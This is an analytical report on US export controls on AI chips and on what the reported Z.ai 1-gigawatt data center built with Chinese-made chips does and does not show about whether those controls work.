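# Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center with Chinese chips and the effectiveness of US export controls

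## What do US export controls on AI chips restrict, and what are they for?

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had finished a 1-gigawatt data center using only Chinese-made chips and had switched part of it on, citing one unnamed person. A gigawatt is enough electricity for roughly 750,000 homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), and a site of that size would be among the largest built by any Chinese AI lab.

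Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to prevent China from getting advanced computing power. These rules require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reviews license applications for most of the goods discussed here under a "presumption of denial", which makes the license requirement close to a ban.

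### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic AI needs, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the market-leading chips, including the H100 of 2022 and the newer Blackwell generation. Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Labs use these chips to train models and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. The computing capacity available for either job is usually called "compute".

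Training is the main reason labs want many chips in one place. A lab splits a single training run across thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange results. Slow links leave expensive processors idle, so the lab needs a cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, parent of the AI lab DeepSeek, owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, and only four other companies in China had that many. Bloomberg's source says Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

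CSIS argues that more efficient software does not reduce this demand for computing power, because companies use each gain in efficiency to build a better model. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that algorithms were improving about threefold a year while the computing resources behind AI grew 4.6-fold.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is nearly useless, so analysts often convert to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of a single H100. If a chip has 60% of that speed, 100,000 of them make 60,000 H100e. Two clusters with the same H100e figure can still do quite different amounts of work, because the conversion leaves out memory, networking and utilization (the share of peak speed that a real job achieves).

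A data center's power can be reported as designed capacity or as IT power. Designed capacity is the power a site is built to draw, regardless of how much it draws now. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, after cooling and other losses. If a site has a designed capacity of 1,000 megawatts, its owner has switched on 300, and cooling and other losses take 50 of those, its IT power is 250 megawatts, a quarter of its designed capacity. Since Z.ai has reportedly switched on only part of its site, the reported gigawatt is presumably designed capacity.

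### Three layers of control

The controls cover finished AI chips, the special memory that goes into them, and the machines that make them.

**Finished chips.** The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), requires a license to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or any computer that contains one. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip typically runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the number of bits gives about the same score for either length. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, which is above the limit of 4,800.

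In October 2023 the US added a second test, "performance density", which is the same score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a company could sell China many small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to link together. Export Compliance Daily reported that the revised rule covers chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their density is 3.2 or more.

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses "foreign direct product" rules, which apply US law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment derives from them. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS reasoned that exporters can presume any chip was made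 with at least one American tool because such tools are so common in chip factories.

What this layer denies China is the quickest route to compute, which is to buy it.

**High-bandwidth memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside a processor so that data reaches it quickly enough to make use of its speed. Almost every AI chip meant for an advanced data center has it. The December 2024 rule controls HBM as a separate good and covers any stack with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. According to BIS, every stack then in production exceeded that. Officials limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth because, as with processors, chip designers could otherwise avoid the limit by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

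The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) target memory shipped separately to Chinese companies that want to attach it to Chinese processors. They don't cover memory already packaged with a processor, because the rules on finished chips cover the combined product. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated explicitly that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM.

**Chipmaking machines.** The third layer is meant to stop China from manufacturing its own substitutes. Here the controls look at the factory as well as the machine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they apply to Chinese plants that make any of the following:

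- logic chips (processors) of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or finer, with modern non-planar transistors
- working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometers or less
- flash storage with 128 layers or more

An exporter needs a license to ship an item it knows is for production at such a plant, even if the item is ordinary. American citizens and companies also need a license to help these plants, for instance by servicing a machine that contains nothing American.

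This layer depends on other countries more than the first two do. The Netherlands and Japan make many of the essential machines, and the 2024 rule largely exempts exporters in countries that BIS trusts to run their own controls. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants tighter controls, told a Senate committee that the "core gap" is that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China tools, parts and servicing. In the same testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he cites extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, as the case where cooperation worked, with the US and Dutch governments coordinating since 2019.

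If the report is right that Z.ai's data center uses only Chinese chips, the first layer of controls doesn't apply to it, because nobody sold Z.ai American chips for the site. The second and third layers still affect it, because they influence how many chips Chinese companies can make and how good those chips are.

### The rules from October 2022 to mid-2026

BIS announced the first package on October 7, 2022. Besides controlling chips and tools, the package restricted sales for any "supercomputer" in China and extended US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on a blacklist.

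CSIS explains that the thresholds covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, so a chip could avoid the restrictions by staying within either limit. Officials expected that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, and that a new design for the Chinese market would take years. They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia blew tiny electrical fuses on the A100 to cut its interconnect speed below the limit, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed only slight re-engineering.

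Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The government did not fix it until October 2023. In the twelve months before the fix, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, although some of those sales were of chips with little use in AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) corrected this by dropping interconnect speed as a test and adding performance density. The bureau's press release (2023) presented the performance density test as a guard against future workarounds. The rule also extended the license requirement to more groups of countries, to make it harder to route chips through a third party.

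The December 2024 package added the memory controls. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), counted 24 newly controlled types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the blacklist. BIS acknowledged that it went further because Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign-made machines that relied on American technology.

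US policy has been less consistent since 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and it did not replace the rule for eighteen months. Feith argues that this accidentally created a loophole. The older restrictions on Chinese companies outside China had been incorporated into the abandoned rule, so a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell servers that its Chinese parent could not. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that such sales require a license.

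Policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it approved the stronger H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Blackwell chips remained blocked. Until a rule of November 2026, there was no serious attempt to regulate remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips over a network and no hardware crosses a border.

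### The listing of Zhipu

Zhipu has faced stricter controls than most Chinese AI companies since January 16, 2025, when BIS put it on the Entity List, the blacklist mentioned above. Nobody may send controlled goods to a listed organization without a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organizations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. It can add an organization if specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that the organization is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

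The notice in the Federal Register (2025) names ten Zhipu companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. It states that they advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but gives no details. According to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not much affect its business, since it already had the core technology it needed.

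The listing covers far more than AI chips. Zhipu's suppliers need a license for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including items they could ship to an unlisted Chinese company without one, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also applies to transfers within China, so a Chinese dealer that lawfully holds American chips needs a license to transfer them to Zhipu. Zhipu can still buy goods outside US jurisdiction, including Chinese chips made without the American inputs that would bring them under it.

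Tom's Hardware's conclusion that the listing left Zhipu with only domestic suppliers is about right for chips bought lawfully in the company's own name. It overstates the limit on Zhipu's compute, because the controls left gaps for rented chips and for subsidiaries. BIS listed ten companies by name, so an unlisted subsidiary is not automatically covered. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close the subsidiary gap with an Affiliates Rule, which would have extended each listing to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

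### What officials said the controls were for

Officials have given several aims, and the emphasis has shifted over time.

The first aim is denial, which in 2022 mainly concerned armed force and repression. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of restricting China's access to advanced computing for "its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", for intelligence work and for surveillance. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Yet the rules apply to civilian buyers across the country. The justification was China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to remove barriers between commercial research and the defense industry. The argument is that if exporters cannot tell which chips will end up in a weapons laboratory, a rule that depends on knowing the end use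 will catch very little. In Feith's paraphrase, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the broader aim of denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries.

By December 2024 officials were also describing delay as a goal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the memory controls as a way to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". Delay is a more modest goal than denying China compute outright, and it is harder to check. A large Chinese data center would count against a policy of denial, but it is much weaker evidence about a policy of delay, because judging delay requires knowing how large the data center would have been, and how soon it would have opened, without the controls.

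The controls are also meant to keep the United States ahead. The same 2024 rule described China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as a detriment to "the technology leadership of the United States and its allies". Feith, speaking as an advocate, argues that the central purpose of export controls is to preserve America's advantage in compute. On that view, the gap between the two countries matters most, and it could widen even if China builds a good deal of compute.

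Wanting the US to lead in technology can also be a reason to sell chips abroad. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set out the terms for H200 exports, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that allowing them under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

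## What is known about Z.ai's gigawatt data center?

### The company

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, and the company now calls itself Z.ai outside China. It develops the GLM (General Language Model) family of AI models and lets anyone download many of them. It trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It listed there on January 8, 2026 and raised HK$4.3 billion (about US$550 million), 70% of it for model research, according to Cyberport (2026), a Hong Kong technology park where Z.ai has a base.

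Z.ai's shares started at HK$116.20 and peaked at HK$2,980 on June 22, when the company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion. By the end of August they had fallen about 60% from that peak, according to Huxiu's *Revenue Up Fourfold, 2 Billion in Losses, Zhipu Has Yet to Prove Itself* (2026). In July Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion) by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to Li Jia's *Cloud Commercialization Speeds Up* (2026).

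Z.ai's revenue is small next to those sums but growing fast. In the first half of 2026 it took in 954 million yuan (about US$140 million), five times as much as a year earlier, and lost 2.07 billion yuan. Customers who use its models over the internet and pay by usage provided 86.5% of that revenue, whereas a year earlier 85% came from installing models on customers' own machines. This shift affects how much compute Z.ai needs, because customers who run GLM in-house generally supply the chips, while those who use it over the internet rely on Z.ai's.

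Z.ai seems to have rented much of its computing power until now. GF Securities' *Deeply Rooted in Large AI Models* (2026) shows Z.ai's research spending on computing services rising from 20 million yuan in 2022 to 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, when it made up about 70% of the research budget. Having its own gigawatt site would be a large change.

### The Bloomberg report, claim by claim

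AInauten's *Z.AI Completes Giant Data Center With Chinese Chips to Train AI* reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's July 20, 2026 story, which describes a finished data center that "houses only Chinese-made chips". ifeng Tech's *Zhipu Said to Have Built a Large AI Data Center* (2026) gives a fuller version of the story in Chinese. It cites only one unnamed person familiar with the matter for the details of the site.

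The first claim is that construction has finished. This could mean that the halls, substations and cooling are complete but most of the racks are empty. Tom's Hardware makes this point, saying that China can build a gigawatt shell much faster than it can produce the chips to fill it.

The vaguest claim is that Z.ai has begun "partially operating" the site. The source gave no figure, so the working part could draw 20 megawatts or 500.

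The 1-gigawatt figure presumably refers to designed capacity, but nobody has said so or said whether the site has a grid connection for the full amount. Bloomberg's comparison with 750,000 homes is a conversion of the same figure, so it adds no evidence for it.

The claim that all the chips are Chinese is the easiest to believe, because the Entity List leaves Z.ai few other chips it can lawfully buy in its own name. The listing also makes the claim less informative, since an insider would be unlikely to tell a reporter if the company had smuggled hardware. None of the reports suggests that it has.

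Bloomberg's source did not name the chip supplier. Tom's Hardware points to Huawei because Z.ai purportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is sensible but still a guess about this site. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* mentions Cambricon and Alibaba as other Chinese AI chip designers, and a company short of compute may well buy from more than one supplier.

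The last claim, in the ifeng Tech version, is that Z.ai has now "built or operates" several clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips. The sentence leaves open whether they are at the new site, in older or rented facilities elsewhere, or both. Even if all of them are at the new site, a few clusters of just over 10,000 chips each would use only a small part of a gigawatt.

The source did not disclose the data center's location, cost or construction timetable, according to Tom's Hardware. The location is the most serious omission, because outsiders could use it to look for the site in satellite images, planning documents and grid approvals. Z.ai did not respond to requests for comment.

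It is also unclear who paid for the data center. The January listing raised about US$550 million, and the US$4 billion share sale closed in July, the same month Bloomberg reported that construction was complete. The July money could buy chips, but it came too late to have paid for most of the construction. The phrase "Z.ai has built" is consistent with Z.ai using earlier private investment, borrowing, or leasing the site from a partner that owns it.

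### The Chinese reports of July 21

The next morning, several Chinese outlets published what looks like separate confirmation. Luo Yidan (2026) wrote in the Beijing News article *Zhipu Acquires XCore Sigma and Sets Up a 1GW Data Center* that the newspaper had "learned" of the site on July 21. Chang (2026) cites "people familiar with the matter" in the South China Morning Post story *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* and adds that Z.ai will use the site to deploy its models as well as train them.

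These reports are probably less independent than they look. Luo's article says, without attribution, that the data center and an acquisition made at the same time fill two key gaps, one in the supply of computing power and the other in getting the most out of it. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Securities Times' *Zhipu's 1GW of Compute and Top Infrastructure Team Fall into Place*, which attributes it to "analysts", and in TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Lands 1GW Domestic Computing Center*, which attributes it to "people familiar with the matter". The most likely explanation for the matching wording and differing attributions is that all three outlets worked from a prepared text.

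If Z.ai or someone close to it wrote that text, the claim comes close to having the company's backing, though off the record. But Bloomberg's story was already out, and the Securities Times attributes the data center claim to "media reports", so the text may have borrowed it. The text also claims less than Bloomberg did. Its verb for the construction, *luodi* (literally "to land"), can describe a project that is under way as well as one that is complete. It gives the power capacity as "1GW-class" and does not say that any part of the site is running.

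The details come from one anonymous source, though a set of near-identical Chinese reports lends some support to the outline. Together, these sources make it likely that a large Z.ai site exists, but they provide little evidence for any particular number.

### How the story hardened

Most of the retellings credit Bloomberg, but many of them made the claims firmer along the way.

Outlets that repeated Bloomberg's report often left out that its source was anonymous. TechNode stated the claims as fact and named Bloomberg only at the end. Bloomberg wrote that the data center "houses" Chinese chips, but *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as "running exclusively" on them. The phrase "powers up 1GW" could also lead readers to mistake the designed capacity for the load. Tom's Hardware uses similar wording in its headline, although its article explains that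 Z.ai has switched on only part of the site.

The Next Web called the site "a 1GW cluster", but Bloomberg's source described a gigawatt building and, separately, some clusters of over 10,000 chips. The difference matters because the chips in a cluster can all work on one job, so a gigawatt cluster would be among the most powerful training machines in the world. The Next Web also warns that the chip details are anonymously sourced and unconfirmed, yet concludes that China's alternative to Nvidia has become a "working, gigawatt-scale data centre".

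Noqta's *China's Z.ai Powers Up 1GW AI Data Center* (2026) goes further. It describes Z.ai as bringing the data center "online" and calls this the "first confirmed case" of a leading lab expanding its training on such a scale with domestic chips, although nobody had confirmed it. *US Sanctions No Longer Hinder the Scaling of Model Training* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT under the name Darth Sahara, also treats the matter as settled in its headline, but its first paragraph says "if the information is confirmed".

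CFi's *Z.AI Builds 1-Gigawatt Data Center Using Only Domestic Chips* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report, makes a weaker claim than the original. It says Z.ai "plans" to use only Chinese chips and has installed at least 10,000 of them at the site so far. If the true number were close to 10,000, the data center would be nearly empty. But CFi names no source, and its figure may be a garbled version of Bloomberg's line about clusters, so it is poor support for a skeptical reading.

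### The share price and XCore Sigma

Z.ai's shares rose sharply on July 21, although the data center had not been confirmed. They were up 19% by mid-morning, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhipu Shares Rise as Much as 19%*, and more than 40% at one point, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center*. They closed up 37% at HK$1,219. Based on the share count implied by the company's value at the end of August, the rise added roughly HK$150 billion (US$19 billion) to Z.ai's market value in a day, several times the total it had ever raised on the stock market.

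The jump in the share price is poor evidence about the data center. Chang notes that the shares had dropped more than 40% over the previous week, so part of the jump was a rebound. Even at the close, they were 23% below the price buyers paid in the July share sale. Investors were also thinking about compute. Two days earlier, Z.ai's rival Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions because it was short of chips. There was also other company news that day.

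That news was the purchase of XCore Sigma, a software company that grew out of a compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. XCore Sigma specializes in "heterogeneous" computing, or getting AI models to run well on chips from different makers. Its compilers translate a model's code into instructions for a particular chip, its runtime software manages the work as it runs, and its inference engines handle users' requests. Nvidia's customers get mature versions of these tools with the hardware. A lab that uses Chinese chips has to do more of this work itself, and poor software leaves much of the chips' capacity unused, so a good compiler team can add as much usable computing power as a lot of extra chips would.

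The purchase is consistent with the claim that Z.ai is committing itself to Chinese hardware. It is also slight evidence against the assumption that Huawei is the only supplier, since software for mixing chips is most useful to a company that has more than one kind.

### What has come out since July

Yicai's *Zhipu Urgently Clarifies* (2026) reports that on July 7, two weeks before the data center story, Z.ai used a stock exchange filing to deny a report that it had abandoned preparations for a share listing in mainland China, and accused those behind the report of malicious hype. None of the coverage of the data center cites a similar filing confirming or denying the site. Z.ai's silence is weak evidence that the data center report was not badly wrong, and would be stronger evidence if that report had been unflattering.

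Z.ai's half-year results of August 31 contain more information about its demand for compute than about the site. Li Jia reports that usage of its online service, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), had grown more than 40-fold since the start of the year, while the cost of processing each token had fallen by about 80%. Together, these figures imply that the total cost of serving users rose roughly eightfold. Z.ai said it was using more Chinese chips for inference under a strategy it calls "All-in-Infra". But its cost of sales rose more than sevenfold from a year earlier, mainly because of fees for computing services, so it was apparently still buying a lot of capacity from others in the months before the site opened.

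Other reporting also describes Z.ai as short of chips. In *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, published by The Information in July, Liu and Osawa reported that Z.ai had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design houses about a processor of its own. They cite three people with direct knowledge of the plan, which is better sourcing than there is for the data center. They write that compute had become a growing constraint because of surging demand and US export controls.

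By September the shortage had eased. Levi Li (2026) writes in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, that Z.ai had raised its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 by 25%, to US$3 billion. This measure multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than revenue over the past year. It stood at US$1 billion in early July and US$1.6 billion in August, so meeting the target would require monthly revenue to nearly double by December.

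Levi Li credits the relief to "fresh financing". A company with new money can relieve a shortage within weeks by renting capacity or buying chips that are already available, and Z.ai could have put those chips in the new data center or anywhere else. The relief therefore doesn't show whether the gigawatt site is filling up quickly or is still mostly empty.

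## How have commentators read the site as evidence about the controls?

Within a day of Bloomberg's report, technology journalists had drawn different conclusions from it about US policy. These were their own inferences, as they quoted no officials or named researchers on the question. Policy researchers have argued about the controls in much more depth, but the arguments discussed below predate the report and concern China's chip industry as a whole.

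### Readings of the site itself

iXBT made the boldest claim in its July 20 headline, that US sanctions no longer hinder the scaling of model training. In the article, Darth Sahara claims only that the site, if confirmed, would be one of the clearest examples of Chinese developers getting around US limits on advanced chips. This is a weaker claim, because getting around the limits could still raise a company's costs, delay its work or reduce performance. The article also gives The Next Web as its source, so it restates that outlet's reading more firmly and is hardly an independent opinion.

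The Next Web wrote that the site "changes the debate about how far export controls can hold". It argued that nobody knew whether Chinese chips could train frontier models (the most capable of their time), not just run them, and that a gigawatt of Chinese chips is "a real answer". Later in the article, it took much of this back, warning that building a cluster doesn't prove the cluster can train a frontier model as efficiently as Nvidia's chips can, and that combining thousands of chips into a stable system is hard. It also called Z.ai's next GLM model the real test, which is inconsistent with its claim that the site already answers the question.

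Tom's Hardware is more skeptical, though its July 21 article never says whether the controls work. It points out that China can build a gigawatt shell faster than it can make the chips to fill one, and argues that Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. It also reports that SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, has little spare capacity for advanced chips, and that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is scarce. These constraints limit how much compute the site can hold. They are evidence of the controls' effectiveness only if the controls caused the shortages, as the restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines are meant to do.

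In ifeng Tech's Chinese version of its story, Bloomberg takes a milder view, calling the site an important step toward replacing the Nvidia chips that China cannot freely buy.

The Chinese coverage mostly treats the site as business news. The Securities Times quotes unnamed industry figures who see competition between AI companies shifting from single models to whole systems that combine models, compute, software and partners. It doesn't mention export controls. Chang draws no lesson about US policy either.

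*What Zhipu's 30 Billion Yuan of Compute Spending Means* (2026), a pseudonymous investor's September 16 column in East Money, discusses the controls but does not mention the gigawatt site. It covers the wider program, about 30 billion yuan (US$4.4 billion) of planned spending on compute. According to the columnist, uncertain supplies of advanced foreign computing power under export controls and the immaturity of Chinese clusters pushed Z.ai into building its own capacity on Chinese chips, an option American labs never had to consider seriously. The column ends triumphantly, but the columnist also warns that if Chinese chips stay worse value for money, the cost disadvantage will grow with the fleet. The column mixes one investor's opinion with an account of what Z.ai's managers told shareholders.

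### An earlier version of the argument

A year earlier, in the summer of 2025, an opinion piece reposted by Telecom Live as *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* had already cited Z.ai as proof that restricting chip exports wasn't working, which it called "painfully obvious." The piece was responding to the launch of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which it said matched or beat Western standards in coding and reasoning at 13% of the cost of DeepSeek's model and ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips.

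That evidence was weak. The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model is a poor guide to how many Z.ai used to train it or needs to serve all its customers. The H20 is also an American chip, so a model running on H20s isn't evidence that Chinese labs could do without American hardware.

Both arguments hold that the controls were failing, but for nearly opposite reasons. The 2025 argument was that Z.ai needed so few chips, and the 2026 argument was that it could get so many. Both could be true, since a lab may become more efficient while it expands. But the 2026 argument depends on large amounts of compute mattering, which is also the assumption behind the controls.

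### The strong argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the full argument that sanctions no longer hinder Chinese labs from scaling. It needs roughly the following steps:

1. The site is full of chips, or soon will be.
2. A gigawatt of Chinese chips is frontier-scale compute, comparable to what leading US labs use.
3. China can build more sites like it.
4. Chinese chips can train leading models as well as run them.
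5. Z.ai needs no American chips.

Taken at face value, Bloomberg's report supports only a narrow version of the fifth step.

The report describes Z.ai as "partially operating" the site, which suggests that it was not full in July, and gives no date for the rest. The size of the 30-billion-yuan (US$4.4 billion) program is another reason to doubt that the site is full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power cost US$6.4 billion. At that rate, Z.ai's program would pay for less than 120 megawatts. This is only weak evidence, because the columnist doesn't say whether the program includes the gigawatt site, and a partner may have bought some of the site's chips.

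The report doesn't give the site's computing capacity either. It ranks the site among the largest built by Chinese AI companies, which doesn't show how it compares with the frontier. The compute also might not all go to training. According to the East Money column, Z.ai's managers said that 40% of the capacity they were paying for would go to training and research, and 60% to serving customers. If they divided a full gigawatt the same way, training and research would get 400 megawatts.

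The evidence that China can repeat the project is a draft national plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan (US$295 billion) on data centers over five years. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan calls for Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology. This shows money and intent, but not that Chinese factories can make enough chips.

Bloomberg's source said the site is intended for training, but that doesn't show that training has taken place, and nobody has named a model that Z.ai trained there.

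The claim about American chips has the best support, because the source said the data center contains only Chinese ones. But Z.ai could still depend on American chips elsewhere. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported on November 28 that new US limits on computing outside China could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model, expected that month, into 2027. If this is right, Z.ai was still relying on foreign data centers four months after part of its own site began running. That would weaken the strong argument more than any doubt about the building does. However, the article gives no source for the delay, so it deserves little weight on its own.

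An argument that depends on five steps can easily fail even if each step is likely. If each step had a 70% chance of being true and the steps were independent, the conclusion would have only a 17% chance. The steps are not independent, since a full site would also suggest that China can make a lot of chips, so the probability would be somewhat higher.

A more modest conclusion, that the controls did not stop a blacklisted company from building a large AI data center, requires only that Z.ai has filled a good part of the site. Whether that means the controls failed depends on what they were supposed to achieve.

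### What would count as success?

The controls could be judged by three aims that officials have stated: denying Chinese labs advanced compute altogether, delaying their access to it, and making the US lead wider than it would otherwise have been. By a fourth standard, the controls work if the labs pay more for the same compute. Commentators often don't say which standard they are using, although every standard except total denial requires estimating what would have happened without the controls.

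Huawei's Horinger site is a useful stand-in for Z.ai's because Epoch AI has estimated Horinger's compute at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. If the working part of Z.ai's data center is the same size, the controls have failed by the standard of denial, since a company on the Entity List has a large, modern AI data center.

Suppose a leading US lab has 1,000,000 H100e and Z.ai, without controls, would have bought Nvidia chips and reached 300,000. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) The US lab would have had about 3 times as much compute as Z.ai without the controls, and it has about 12 times as much with them. If the goal of the controls is to widen the gap, the same site is evidence that they worked.

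The second verdict depends entirely on the assumption that Z.ai could have afforded 300,000 H100e, which nobody can observe. If it could have afforded only 90,000, the US lead would have been 11 to 1 instead of 12 to 1, and the controls would have made almost no difference. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the controls worked, and their defenders also have to argue that a shortage of chips, rather than of money or demand, held Z.ai back.

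There is some evidence that the controls constrained Z.ai. According to the East Money column, demand rose tenfold when the company released GLM-5 in February 2026. Z.ai ran out of computing power within the week and stopped selling its coding subscription for half a year. It would probably have recovered sooner if it had been free to buy Nvidia chips, although a tenfold jump in demand would strain any lab. It began selling the subscription again after the July share sale, which suggests that money was also part of the problem.

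Cost is easier to measure. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply a capital cost of about US$79,000 per H100e, which one could compare with the cost of a similar site using Nvidia chips. But a higher price matters strategically only if it leads Chinese labs to buy less compute. Investors gave Z.ai billions of dollars in 2026, so it can afford to pay much more for compute for a while.

### Controls as half of a strategy

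CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote before the end of 2025, rejects total denial as the standard for export controls. It pairs the controls, which restrict China's supply of compute, with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships, which expand the US supply. The aim is for the United States to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. On this view the controls can't be judged alone, because a Chinese lab could double its compute and still lose ground if American labs triple theirs.

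Harithas argues that the decisive factor is whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one of its labs to match the American ones, rather than how many chips each country has in total. Although he expected the US to have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, he thought China could probably already match the largest US training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It would do so by combining smuggled chips, Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, and Chinese-made chips. He expected this approach to fail later, since training a single frontier model might take millions of chips by 2030.

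A large Z.ai site therefore wouldn't refute Harithas's account of the controls, because he predicted that China would concentrate its compute in this way. An all-Chinese site at the frontier would still fit his account poorly, since he expected China to need foreign chips to reach it. His account would be refuted if China kept up as the frontier came to require millions of chips. That makes it hard to test before the end of the decade, which helps anyone defending the policy now.

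Harithas also complains that analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what matters, and so alternate between praising and condemning the controls. The reaction to Z.ai's data center fits that description well. He adds that China has reasons to hide some large clusters and to publicize modest targets as a distraction, so outsiders should be slow to draw conclusions from any single reported site.

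### The case that the controls are working

David Feith gave a more confident defense of the controls to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, less than six weeks before Bloomberg's report. He argued that compute is likely to decide the AI contest and that China is falling further behind in compute. He said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only about 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

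The figures on chip power come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, so the two men's agreement on this point reflects a single finding. McGuire was responding to the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, made partly out of worry that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and estimated production, and concluded that Huawei was losing ground because it could not overcome the controls.

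Feith also pointed to China's response. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had complained publicly of chip shortages, Beijing objected to the controls, and brokers went to great lengths to smuggle chips. He called these signs of a policy that is "biting". They are good evidence that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can easily get, but they don't show how much compute the controls have kept from China. Chinese buyers would hardly go to the trouble of smuggling if the controls had no effect, but Feith himself cited a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, so the controls evidently missed a great deal.

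He criticized the government's handling of the policy. He said 2026 was on course to have the fewest additions to the Entity List in a decade, and he urged senators to pass bills against smuggling, rented computing and the sale of chipmaking machines. If the data center's chips are all Chinese, only the bill on machines would do much about it.

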